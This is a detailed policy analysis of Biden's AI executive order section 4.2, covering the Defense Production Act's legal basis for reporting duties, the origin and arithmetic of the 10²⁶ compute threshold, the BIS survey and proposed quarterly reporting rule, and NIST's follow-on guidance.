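Mehra starts from the DPA's purpose, which is to supply the country with the goods it needs for defense. The act's main powers direct production or help pay for it, and a demand for safety information from AI developers looks out of place beside them.

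The reply is that section 705 of the Defense Production Act is a separate power, which Congress expressly extended to studies of industry. To know whether it can count on an industry, a government has to ask what companies make and whether a saboteur could stop them. Biden also presented section 4.2 of the order as a matter of supply, meant to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". That argument relies heavily on the word "safe" to turn a law about adequate supply into one about whether the product is dangerous.

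Mehra concedes that section 705 is worded broadly and would give the President significant discretion over reporting by AI developers. But he may use it only for "the enforcement or the administration" of the DPA, so in her view the questions put to developers must serve the act's purposes. She cites *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court looked for a clear connection between an order by President Clinton and the aims of the statute it relied on.

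In the government's favor, section 705 lets the President decide what is "necessary or appropriate", and the 2003 amendment treats an industry study as a proper use of the power. Questions about training plans, computing clusters and the theft of weights fit easily into such a study. Requiring companies to report red-team results is harder to defend, because a test of whether a chatbot could help a terrorist grow a pathogen measures a danger that the product creates and relates only indirectly to what the industry can do for national defense.

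Much then depends on what "national defense" means. The DPA's definition includes military and energy production, homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Mehra argues that Biden was instead addressing general social harms such as bias, fraud and job losses. This is the weakest part of her case, because the passages she quotes to show the purpose of the reports come from sections 1 and 2 of the order, where Biden set out his aims for AI policy as a whole. Section 4.2 refers to national defense and critical infrastructure, and its interim list covers biological weapons and cyberattacks but omits bias.

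Mehra has a stronger case for doubting that AI models themselves count as critical infrastructure. The DPA's definition of that term does include computer systems whose loss would badly damage national security, the economy or public health. But she points out that the act mostly addresses shortages, and nobody thinks the country is short of AI.

She also argues from history. Earlier presidents used the DPA to expand mining during the Cold War, speed up the Trans-Alaska pipeline, develop synthetic fuels, and get ventilators and masks to hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each time, the country needed something tangible, whereas Biden was acting on risks that might never materialize. She thinks Trump and Biden had already gone too far when they invoked the act for meat-processing plants and baby formula.

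However, these examples mainly involve directing production or paying for it, and an order to make ventilators disrupts a business far more than a list of questions does. A survey is also most useful before a crisis, while there is still time to act on the answers. Congress has widened the act's definition of national defense several times, adding energy in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 11, 2001. One side can cite these changes as evidence that the act has never been only about weapons, and the other can cite them as evidence that expanding its scope has required legislation.

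Mehra's final argument uses the major questions doctrine, under which courts are reluctant to find that Congress delegated power over a matter of great economic or political importance unless it did so clearly. She acknowledges that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to agency regulations, and says only that it is "not inconceivable" they would extend it to an order like this one. She gives no figures for the cost of complying. Reporting takes staff and money, but a company that can afford to train one of these models can probably cover that expense. She also warns that compliance could delay products, though section 4.2 doesn't make companies wait for approval.

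The disagreement is narrower than it seems. Mehra thinks courts would probably defer to a President who made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, so she accepts that the government can demand some information of this kind. She objects mostly to Biden's reasons and the risks he chose. She even suggests a President could require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses such as cyberattacks. That would include a duty to test, which section 4.2 did not clearly require.

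The open-ended reporting duty may have been a bigger legal risk than any of the premises Mehra attacks. A survey normally ends when the agency has its answers, but Biden wanted companies to keep reporting for as long as they developed such models. Section 705 allows the President to require reports and record-keeping by regulation, so a standing duty was possible, but it would have been harder to defend as a study of industry.

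The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) mentions that some members of Congress opposed Biden's use of DPA money to expand production of clean energy technologies. That dispute was about subsidies under a different part of the act, and it doesn't settle how far the government may go in requesting information.

### No court ruling, and a statute on short extensions

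No court appears to have decided whether the reporting duty was lawful. Mehra, writing in January 2025, cites no ruling on it and discusses court review only as a possibility. Trump revoked the order the same month, which removed the obvious target for a lawsuit.

The information power outlived the order, although Congress has recently renewed the DPA for only months at a time. The extension that ended the 2025 lapse ran to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The next expiry date was September 30, but The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that Trump invoked the act on October 22, 2026, to allow financial support for oil projects. This suggests that Congress had extended the act again, probably to December 11, the date in the Senate's stopgap bill.

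Congress will then face several other deadlines, and The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists further temporary extensions among the likely outcomes. The DPA Modernization Act would instead extend the expiring powers to September 30, 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but as of August 13, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

It isn't clear what would happen to section 705 if the DPA lapsed. Under its wording, the President keeps the information power while the act is in effect and for two years afterwards. But section 705 isn't among the four provisions that the Congressional Research Service lists as outlasting the rest of the act. The two extra years may be meant for finishing inquiries into events while the act was in force, which would do little to help a government that wanted reports on new models.

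The act has lapsed before, from October 1990 to August 1991, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. That period included the Gulf War, and Mehra notes that President George H. W. Bush used an executive order to reproduce some of the act's provisions until the war ended.

### The separate duties of cloud providers

None of this affects the order's plans for cloud providers in sections 4.2(c) and (d), which rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. On the day he signed the order, Biden notified the Speaker of the House that he was using the act for those two subsections.

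President Obama had declared the emergency in 2015, in Executive Order 13694, over malicious cyber activity from abroad. On his last full day in office in January 2021, Trump took further steps against foreign hackers who used American cloud services, in Executive Order 13984. Biden took his definitions of cloud services from Trump's order, so this part of section 4.2 has a history separate from the pledges.

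The cloud duties also differ because a provider would report what its foreign customers were doing, while a developer reporting under the DPA describes its own models. A provider would have nothing to report about an American company training a model in an American data center. The concern is also narrower, since these rules are about models that could help with cyberattacks, not biological weapons.

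The legal route was also slower for cloud providers. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to "require" reports from developers, but to "propose regulations" for cloud providers. The Secretary had 90 days to propose rules on reporting training runs and 180 days to propose rules on checking the identity of resellers' customers. The second set could include exemptions, for example where a reseller already followed good security practices.

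The two sets of duties rested on different statutes, so either could have remained in force without the other. If a court had accepted Mehra's argument about the DPA, developers could have stopped reporting, but cloud providers would still have had to follow any rules the Secretary had made under the emergency statute.

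## Where did the compute thresholds come from?

Section 4.2 of the order set the amounts of computation above which developers and cloud providers had duties. The best known is 10²⁶ operations for training a model. The White House commitments contain no such number, but they were aimed at much the same models, those more powerful than any on the market in 2023. People outside the government had suggested 10²⁶ before Biden signed the order, but no public account seems to establish who chose it.

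### Words in the pledges, numbers in the order

*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien) highlights that the July pledges explicitly targeted models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2023), a defense think tank, pointed out that the pledges didn't apply to new models only as capable as GPT-4. They also seemed to exclude narrow-purpose systems. A model that only designs proteins, for example, could be dangerous without being more powerful "overall" than a chatbot.

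The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the pledges cover every later model that is more powerful than the ones on the White House's list. If it means the day of each release, the threshold rises whenever anyone releases a better model, and the pledges would not cover a very powerful model if a more powerful one was already out.

For the September group, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". Under this wording, a company whose best model is far behind GPT-4 has to test its next, better model even if that is also behind GPT-4, which the July wording would not have required. The change made sense for these eight companies, since none of them had a model on the July list of frontier models. But it also meant that two signatories could release equally capable models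 and have different obligations.

The order's thresholds, in the Federal Register, replace these comparisons with quantities.

| Text | What it covers | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| July pledges | Generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier | No measure given |
| September pledges | Generative models more powerful overall than the company's own best | No measure given |
| Order, models in general | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Count the operations |
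| Order, biological models | Models trained with more than 10²³ operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Count the operations and check the data |
| Order, computing clusters | Machines in one data center, with fast links between them, that can perform 10²⁰ operations per second | Add up the machines' peak speeds |

Biden set a threshold a thousand times lower than the general one for models trained on biological sequence data, which are strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA or proteins. The lower threshold covered some of the narrow systems that the pledges seemed to miss.

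The lower threshold of 10²³ fits poorly with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, since a model trained mainly on protein sequences is hardly trained on "broad data". The threshold makes most sense if the numbers temporarily replaced the definition. The order's text partly supports this reading, because it requires reports for "any model" above the thresholds until the Secretary of Commerce sets other technical conditions.

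### What the numbers amount to

The 10²⁶ figure is the total number of operations used to train a model, while 10²⁰ operations per second is the speed of a computing cluster. News reports often confused the two. CIO Dive and ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* both gave the training threshold as 10²⁶ operations per second, which is a million times the speed at which the order required owners to report a cluster.

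The total depends on how fast the chips can run, how much of that speed the developer actually gets, and how long training lasts:

operations = peak speed × utilization × time in seconds

At full speed, a cluster exactly at the order's threshold would reach the training threshold in a million seconds (10²⁰ × 10⁶ = 10²⁶), or about 11.6 days. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed because chips sit idle until data arrives or other chips finish their work. At 40% utilization, the same run would take about 29 days, so a company with a reportable cluster could train a reportable model in about a month.

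The number of chips needed to reach the cluster threshold depends on their numerical precision, or how many bits they use to store each number. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Reaching the threshold would take about 100,000 H100s at 16 bits, or about 50,000 at 8 bits.

The order doesn't specify which precision to use. It refers to a cluster's theoretical maximum capacity "for training AI", which would rule out a precision too coarse for training. But developers can train with both 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, so the owner of 60,000 H100s could reasonably argue either way about whether it had to report.

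The two precisions are easy to mix up. An anonymous online repost of the order repeated a Twitter user's estimate that 10²⁶ operations would take about 28 million H100-hours and cost around $50 million, and that the cluster threshold meant around 50,000 H100s. The hours estimate implies about 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip, but the cluster estimate implies 2 × 10¹⁵. The cost estimate also seems to assume that the chips run at full speed. At 40% utilization and the same hourly price, the run would cost about $125 million.

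Precision matters less for the training threshold, which counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. But the order's definition covers any "mathematical operation or assignment" involving the relevant kind of number, and assignment in programming means storing a value. Read literally, the definition would include steps that engineers usually leave out when they count additions and multiplications.

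A developer could also cross the training threshold with a much smaller cluster. With 25,000 H100s running at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, this would take about 116 days. The company would have to report the model but not the cluster. The same would be true if it divided its machines between two data centers, because the cluster threshold applies only to machines in a single data center.

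This gap was more serious for the planned rules on cloud providers. Until the Secretary decided otherwise, those rules would apply only to a model that was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on a cluster that met the size threshold. A foreign customer could avoid the rules by renting 25,000 chips and taking four months to train the model.

### A line above every model of 2023

Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4. The order's threshold was almost five times higher. In a briefing before Biden signed the order, a senior official said the threshold would "not catch any system currently on the market", according to CIO Dive. MeriTalk reports that the official also said it wouldn't catch systems trained by graduate students "or even professors".

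Paul Scharre of CNAS, who attended a briefing, gives a fuller account in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023). He recalled an official saying that the administration had set the threshold to exclude current models but probably cover the next generation of leading ones. This is the best evidence that the order kept the pledges' aim of covering only future models. It is secondhand, but it matches what CIO Dive and MeriTalk reported.

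The European Union set a lower threshold, which includes GPT-4. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations.

The order and the pledges didn't cover exactly the same models. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could easily outperform GPT-4 and fall under the July pledges while staying below the order's general threshold of 10²⁶. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) place Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B above 10²⁵ operations, and knew of no model above 10²⁶. Google and Meta released both models after signing the July pledges. Neither model crossed the order's general threshold, but whether the pledges covered them depends on whether they were more powerful "overall" than the models of July 2023.

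The fixed threshold was bound to cover more models over time. Henshall cites Epoch's finding that the compute used to train AI models had doubled about every six months for a decade. At that rate, leading developers would have passed 10²⁶ around May 2024, about 14 months after GPT-4's release. But ABC News reported in September 2024 that no publicly available model met the threshold yet, though some companies had probably begun building one.

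Epoch's data from July 2024, which Pistillo and colleagues used, listed more than 200 models above 10²³ operations, up from two in 2017. Their count of zero above 10²⁶ is now out of date. A current count is hard to establish because many developers don't publish how much computation they use, and outsiders have to estimate it. If the six-month doubling had continued until October 2026, the largest training runs would be about 30 times the threshold, but that is a projection from an old trend.

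### Who chose 10²⁶?

The idea of regulating AI by computation was familiar in Washington well before the order. On April 19, 2023, Jason Matheny of RAND, a research organization that often advises the government, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Pistillo and colleagues cite this testimony (Matheny 2023) in *Artificial Intelligence* as proposing that companies report training runs above 10²⁷ operations, ten times the figure in the order. Defense Daily reports that he also suggested using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. Section 4.2 of the order, which Biden signed six months later, has a very similar structure.

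Two of the companies that signed in July had already raised the idea of a compute threshold. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed a threshold based on capability or on resources such as computation as a starting point for governing superintelligence. Three days later, Microsoft suggested that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today" for deciding which models to regulate. The pledges still used the vaguer language about the industry frontier.

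Other proposals in 2023 varied widely in where they set the threshold and what would happen above it. In July, Gillian Hadfield and colleagues proposed a national registry of large models, with a threshold just above GPT-4's capabilities, which resembles the pledges more than the order. In September, Nicolas Moës and Frank Ryan of The Future Society, a think tank, also chose 10²⁶ operations, but as the threshold for prohibiting development. In October, the Campaign for AI Safety, an activist group, called for a ban above 10²⁴ operations, which would have covered GPT-4.

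The closest match came from Jeff Alstott, also of RAND, who testified on September 19, 2023, six weeks before the order. Pistillo and colleagues cite his testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, for a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Between them, the two RAND witnesses had suggested most of what appears in section 4.2: the DPA, the reports on clusters and training runs, and the 10²⁶ threshold. RAND is therefore a plausible source, but the similarity doesn't prove that the drafters relied on the testimony. An official might have suggested 10²⁶ to Alstott, or both might have relied on earlier discussions. The drafters and Alstott could also have reached the figure independently, since anyone who wanted a round number above Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 would probably have chosen 10²⁶, the next power of ten.

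Officials have said more about why they cared about computation than about how they picked the number. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan describes a small group who arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced that computing power was central to AI. He traces his own conviction to the release of GPT-3 in 2020 and to research on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers use more computation to train them. The group spent its first two years on export controls on AI chips to China. So by 2023, the White House had people who were used to measuring AI by computing power.

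There is even less evidence about how the other two thresholds were chosen. The cluster threshold may follow from the training threshold, since a cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds. The biological threshold doesn't follow from either of them. It is a thousand times lower than the training threshold, and the order doesn't explain why.

### The case for counting computation

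The strongest practical argument for a compute threshold is that developers can apply it before training a model. The order required companies to report planned training, so they needed to know in advance whether a model would be covered. A developer can estimate the computation beforehand because it has to reserve and pay for the chips. It can't run capability tests on a model it hasn't trained, and Pistillo and colleagues note that performance sometimes improves in surprising leaps. The pledges could use a vaguer test because their red-teaming promise concerns public releases, and by then the company has a finished model it can compare with others.

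A compute threshold also leaves less room for dispute. Under the pledges, each company can judge for itself whether its new model is "overall more powerful", and has an incentive to decide that it isn't. Officials could check a company's reported computation against the number of chips it used and how long it ran them.

Another advantage of the threshold is that it spares university laboratories and small companies from reporting, because a run of 10²⁶ operations takes tens of millions of dollars' worth of chip time. Pistillo and colleagues see this as a way to focus on potentially dangerous systems without burdening everyone else. A much lower threshold would also burden the government, which would have to read the additional reports.

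The high threshold may also have reduced the risk of a lawsuit. Charles Blanchard, a former Air Force general counsel, told Henshall that using the DPA to require disclosure was already "very aggressive". But he thought a challenge was unlikely, because almost all the companies that might be covered were already working with the government voluntarily. The pledges helped the order by giving the companies most likely to sue a cooperative relationship with the administration.

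### The case against, and the replies

Critics mainly object that computation is a poor measure of danger. Sara Hooker, who then led the nonprofit research division of Cohere, one of the September signatories, argued in a July 2024 paper that there was "no clear scientific support" for using computation as a proxy for risk. Even Scharre called it a "crude proxy" for a model's capabilities, which are what policymakers really worry about. He also said experts didn't know how to define the models that were dangerous enough to need reporting.

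Supporters mostly concede this but say nothing else is better. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told ABC News that the number of operations was "sort of the best thing we have". Pistillo and colleagues recommend using a threshold as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny, and the order used it in roughly that way. A company whose model crossed 10²⁶ operations had to answer questions about it, but the model wasn't legally classed as dangerous. Any test results would be better evidence of danger than the number of operations.

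This also answers an objection from the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, who asked, "what if that's the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer?" Under the order, the developer of such a model would have to send the government some reports but could keep training it. His objection is stronger against a ban like the one Moës and Ryan proposed.

A more serious problem is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the amount needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026, well under the threshold. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face said that policymakers had adopted the measure in "good faith", but that it was already starting to become obsolete as smaller models improved.

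One reply is that a new ability will often appear first in the largest models, whose developers have to report. Officials would then have some warning before cheaper models gained the same ability. But officials wouldn't learn from the reports who was building the cheaper models, and those developers might be less careful than the leading companies.

Lowering the threshold as efficiency improves would also bring in many ordinary models. California State Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored a bill that also used 10²⁶, defended the figure as a clear way to exclude models that tests had shown couldn't cause critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but later state laws use the same number.

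The 10²⁶ training threshold also leaves out computation used after training, even though a model can become more capable by spending longer on each answer. The reporting duty for clusters partly makes up for this, because it depends on a cluster's capacity for training and not on how the owner uses it. A company that used a huge cluster only to answer customers' questions would still have to report the cluster, though not what its models could do.

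The order is also vague about what counts as training. Developers usually train a model on a large body of data and then adjust it with further training, called fine-tuning. The EU's act counts the computation used in both stages, plus any used to generate artificial training data. The order refers only to the computing power used to train the model, so it isn't clear whether a company that slightly modified someone else's covered model would have to file its own reports.

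Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told Henshall that companies might also design their models to stay just below the threshold, especially if reporting put trade secrets at risk. The DPA's confidentiality rules reduce that risk, and limiting compute would put a developer at a serious disadvantage in competing to build the best model. A company that can get similar performance with slightly less compute has more reason to stay below the threshold.

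Jernite also worried that a widely used product can do a great deal of harm without being very powerful. A compute threshold is badly suited to that problem, and the order addressed part of it separately, through its guidance for users of AI. Pistillo and colleagues accept that computation doesn't track every risk and suggest combining it with other measures.

They also want any threshold to come with a way of updating it, which the order had. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to replace the interim numbers, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and then to revise the new ones regularly. BIS later proposed changes. Buchanan's experience with chip exports suggests why such revisions are necessary. He told ChinaTalk that the 2022 controls should have used the measure of chip performance that the government adopted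 only in 2023, and that he would love "mulligans", or second attempts, with anything so technical.

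## Did companies ever report under the order?

Companies almost certainly reported to the government at least once. In January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to developers of powerful models, and it later wrote that it had collected their answers. Regular reporting doesn't seem to have begun. BIS proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024, but there is no sign that it finalized the rule before Trump revoked the order.

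Nearly everything known about the survey comes from officials, who didn't name the companies that answered or say how many there were.

### The survey of January 2024

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce until January 28, 2024 to require reports. BIS issued the survey on January 26, according to the Federal Register notice (2024) that proposed the later rule. It went to companies that BIS had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models.

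On January 29, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that agencies had used the DPA to "compel" developers to report. The dates suggest this referred to the survey, and the law firm Mayer Brown drew the same inference in *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development*.

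The January announcement is good evidence that the government had asked for information, but not that anyone had supplied it. The White House wrote that companies "now must share" the information, and few could have completed a detailed survey in three days. For cloud providers, the announcement described only a proposed Commerce Department rule on their foreign customers, so they didn't yet have to report anything.

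In *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, a news report from that January, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the survey as requiring companies to share information "every time they train a new large language model". However, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later called it a "pilot survey". Under the proposed rule, companies that had completed the survey would have to report anything that had changed since, which would have been largely unnecessary if they had been sending updates all along. BIS probably asked only one round of questions, which falls short of the "ongoing" reporting that Biden had ordered.

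In a 2024 interview with The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, White House AI adviser Buchanan linked the reports to the pledges, saying the government was using the DPA to make sure companies ran "the safety tests that they said they would perform". But BIS chose the survey's recipients by what they were developing, regardless of whether they had signed the pledges, so the survey was at most a check on whether some signatories had kept their promises.

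The September notice is the best evidence that companies answered. In it, BIS said it had "collected information responsive to the requirements of section 4.2(a)" and referred to companies that had completed the survey. Those companies could have used their public comments to contradict a false claim, so BIS had good reason to be accurate.

The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), an October press release, went further, stating that companies had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. That single sentence, in a document meant to celebrate the order, is the only specific official account of what companies reported. It doesn't mention the protection of model weights, the subject on which the signatories had disclosed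 the least.

### Did any model or cluster cross the thresholds?

When it published the proposed rule, BIS estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It also wrote that "all or virtually all models in use" were below the training threshold.

Oddly, the range still started at zero more than seven months after a mandatory survey. BIS may have kept the range wide to avoid revealing confidential answers. It may also not have known who owned every large cluster, because it had surveyed only companies that were developing or planning to develop models. Cluster owners with no plans to train a model don't seem to have received a demand, although the order covered them too.

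The estimate also makes the October press release harder to interpret. If almost no model in use had crossed 10²⁶ operations, most of the red-team results must have come from models that were below the threshold or not yet in use. Both are plausible. BIS had addressed the survey to developers of "potential" dual-use foundation models, and companies may have described tests of their existing models.

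It is also unclear whether the clusters met the order's threshold. The Commerce Department described them as capable of training powerful models, but a smaller cluster can do that too if it runs for long enough. Companies may therefore have filed reports in 2024 even though no model or cluster was large enough to require one.

### How quarterly reporting would have worked

The rule first appeared publicly on BIS's list of planned regulations, at the earliest stage of preparation, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech, US Persons Controls* (July 2024). BIS announced the full proposal on September 9 and published it in the Federal Register two days later. The proposal would have added an AI section to BIS's industrial survey regulations.

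The reporting duty would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organizations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. It would also have applied to universities and nonprofits. A foreign company training a model abroad would have been exempt unless it trained the model through an American subsidiary.

Reporting would have followed these steps:

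1. Four times a year, on January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15, a company would email BIS if it was conducting a training run above the threshold or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months.
2. BIS would send the company questions, which it would have to answer within 30 days.
3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. It would have seven days to answer any follow-up questions, though it could ask for more time.
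4. Once a company had nothing more to report, it would confirm this for seven quarters in a row and could then stop.

Officials could therefore have learned of a training run up to six months before it started. But a company that decided in late April to begin training in June wouldn't have had to tell BIS until July 15, when the run was already underway.

The reporting schedule was better suited to collecting training plans than test results. Under the text of the rule, BIS would send questions after a company reported a training run or a new cluster, but developers do much of their red-teaming on a finished model. A company that finished training in May and ran its main tests in September might only have had to confirm in October that it had no new activities. In its explanation of the rule, BIS said companies would also report updates to earlier information, which would have covered those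 tests, but the text didn't make this clear. The gap would have mattered less for the largest developers, since they usually have another run planned and would soon have received new questions.

### Changes to the thresholds

BIS kept the two main numbers from the order but changed several of the conditions around them.

| Condition | The order | The proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
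| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's peak speed | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰, "without sparsity" |
| Links between machines | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of the cluster | A single data center | Not specified |
| Fine-tuning | Not mentioned | Counts as training |

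Requiring faster links would have excluded some clusters whose machines exchange data too slowly to be well suited to training very large models. Dropping the requirement that machines be in a single data center would have brought in others, because machines at different sites would have counted together if fast enough links joined them. However, the proposed rule still referred to "data center networking", which a company might have argued meant connections inside one building.

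Sparsity lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero, which can double its advertised speed. By excluding it, BIS prevented one kind of dispute over a cluster's size. BIS also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, in line with industry practice. But neither BIS nor the order said which numerical precision to use.

The rule also partly clarified how the order treated fine-tuning. A company that adjusted someone else's model would have had to report only if its own training run used more than 10²⁶ operations, which would have exempted nearly everyone who modifies an existing model. BIS didn't say whether a developer had to count its fine-tuning together with the original training toward the threshold.

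### The questions on testing and security

BIS would have asked about four topics. Three of them (training, model weights and red-team results) came almost word for word from the order. The fourth was any other information about the safety and reliability of these models, or about risks that raised national security concerns. BIS presented this last topic as required by the order, but section 4.2(a)(i) lists only the first three. The rule also allowed questions beyond these four, so BIS could have asked about almost anything related to safety.

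BIS repeated the order's interim list of red-teaming subjects in its explanation of the rule, but not in the rule's text. The list covered four subjects and left out chemical weapons. However, the BIS press release gave examples of red-teaming that included tests of whether a model could help with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Since the rule didn't limit the questions to the interim list, BIS could have asked about those tests too.

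BIS could also have asked about bias, because the rule kept the order's broad definition of red-teaming. But BIS gave only national defense reasons for collecting test results, so it would have had trouble justifying questions about topics such as discrimination in hiring.

In explaining the rule, BIS said it needed the results of red-team testing "that the company has conducted". This is the best evidence that BIS, the agency enforcing the duty, understood that companies had to disclose tests but did not have to run them. The rule's text omits those words and requires a model's results in "relevant" red-team testing. It also omits the order's reference to NIST's guidelines, so a company would have learned from BIS's questions which tests the agency considered relevant.

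BIS also tried to connect the questions more closely to the DPA's purpose than Biden had. It pointed out that makers of military aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that the armed forces couldn't depend on models that behaved unpredictably or that an enemy could disable. This explains the questions about reliability and security well. The connection was much less direct for tests of whether a model could help terrorists, where BIS argued that the results would show whether the defense industry needed investment to counter the danger.

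### Cost, secrecy and public comments

BIS estimated that the reports would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 per quarter, roughly two weeks' work for one person. Even if only five companies had to report, each would need about half of one employee's time. BIS described the companies likely to be covered as "well-resourced", and the cost would be trivial for a business that can afford a training run of this size. The estimate doesn't include commercial harm from leaks of the reported information.

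The risk of theft was more serious than the paperwork. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it. The DPA bars officials from publishing a company's answers, but a foreign intelligence service could still have stolen them. Files describing how each leading developer guarded its weights would have been a valuable target. Companies would have emailed their quarterly notifications, and BIS would have told them separately how to submit the detailed answers.

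The public had 30 days to comment, until October 11, 2024. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected to the use of compute thresholds. The center hadn't signed the commitments, so its objection doesn't show what the signatories thought of the rule.

Buchanan had described the companies as cooperative in his June 2024 interview with the Washington AI Network. He said they had told officials "many times" that they supported the new AI Safety Institute, and that they had lent it technical expertise and promised early access to their systems. This cooperation was voluntary, and he was speaking three months before BIS proposed the rule. A company that welcomed voluntary government testing could still oppose mandatory quarterly reports backed by criminal penalties.

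### What became of the rule and the answers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), was still only a proposal when AGORA collected its copy in mid-November 2024. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, just over three months after the comment period closed. In February 2026, an automated tracker's entry for the proposal showed no matching final rule. A tracker can miss documents, but the rule very probably never took effect. It is unclear whether BIS formally withdrew it or just abandoned it.

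The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports, but not BIS's authority to send surveys. That authority comes from the DPA and from Executive Order 13603 of 2012, which delegated it to the Commerce Department. While both remain in force, BIS could survey AI developers again without a new order from the President.

It is also unclear whether BIS kept the answers from 2024, shared them with other agencies or used them in any decision. The confidentiality rule is part of the DPA, so it continued to protect the answers after the order was revoked. Because of that rule, outsiders can't check what the Commerce Department said it had received.

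## What did NIST do with the testing and security pledges?

NIST turned the testing and security pledges into much more detailed advice than either the companies or Biden had written. Its draft guidance on misuse also brought back the pledge to reward outsiders for finding flaws, which the order had left out. But NIST doesn't appear to have finished that guidance, which was supposed to determine which test results companies had to report to the government.

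The pledges and NIST's work influenced each other. In the July 2023 text, the White House gave two examples of shared standards companies might adopt: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and "future standards related to red-teaming, safety, and societal risks". Three months later, Biden told NIST to write guidance on red-teaming and to extend the framework to generative AI. In its draft guidance on misuse, NIST then cited the pledges as a model for companies' public reports.

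### What the order asked NIST to write

Section 4.1(a) of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gave NIST 270 days, until July 26, 2024, to complete its tasks. Three of those tasks led to the documents that matter most for the pledges.

| Task in section 4.1(a) | Document | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| (i)(A): a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI | Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | Final, July 26, 2024 |
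| (i)(B): a companion to the Secure Software Development Framework | Secure development practices for AI models (SP 800-218A) | Final, July 26, 2024 |
| (ii): guidelines for red-teaming, including guidelines on managing the risks of dual-use foundation models | Guidance on managing misuse risk (AI 800-1) | Second draft, January 15, 2025 |

NIST released the first two documents and a first draft of the third on the day of the deadline. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* calls this a "down-to-the-wire rollout". NIST also released Dioptra that day, a platform for measuring how much certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance. Dioptra fits another part of the order, in which Biden told NIST to help make testing environments available. Biden also asked for an initiative on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, but NIST only had to launch it by the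 deadline.

### The Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile, adapts the 2023 framework to models that produce text, images and other content. It describes 12 risks, including help with weapons, false statements, bias and environmental damage, then suggests a long list of actions. NIST acknowledges that not every action applies to everyone, so companies can choose the ones that suit them.

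The red-teaming pledge covers the ways a model could help someone carry out cyberattacks on other systems. In its profile, NIST also recommends testing for attacks on the model itself, such as prompt injection (feeding it text that makes it behave in unintended ways) and data poisoning (tampering with its training data). The companies pledged testing by both insiders and outsiders, and NIST adds that they should make sure the people running these exercises aren't directly involved in developing the same model.

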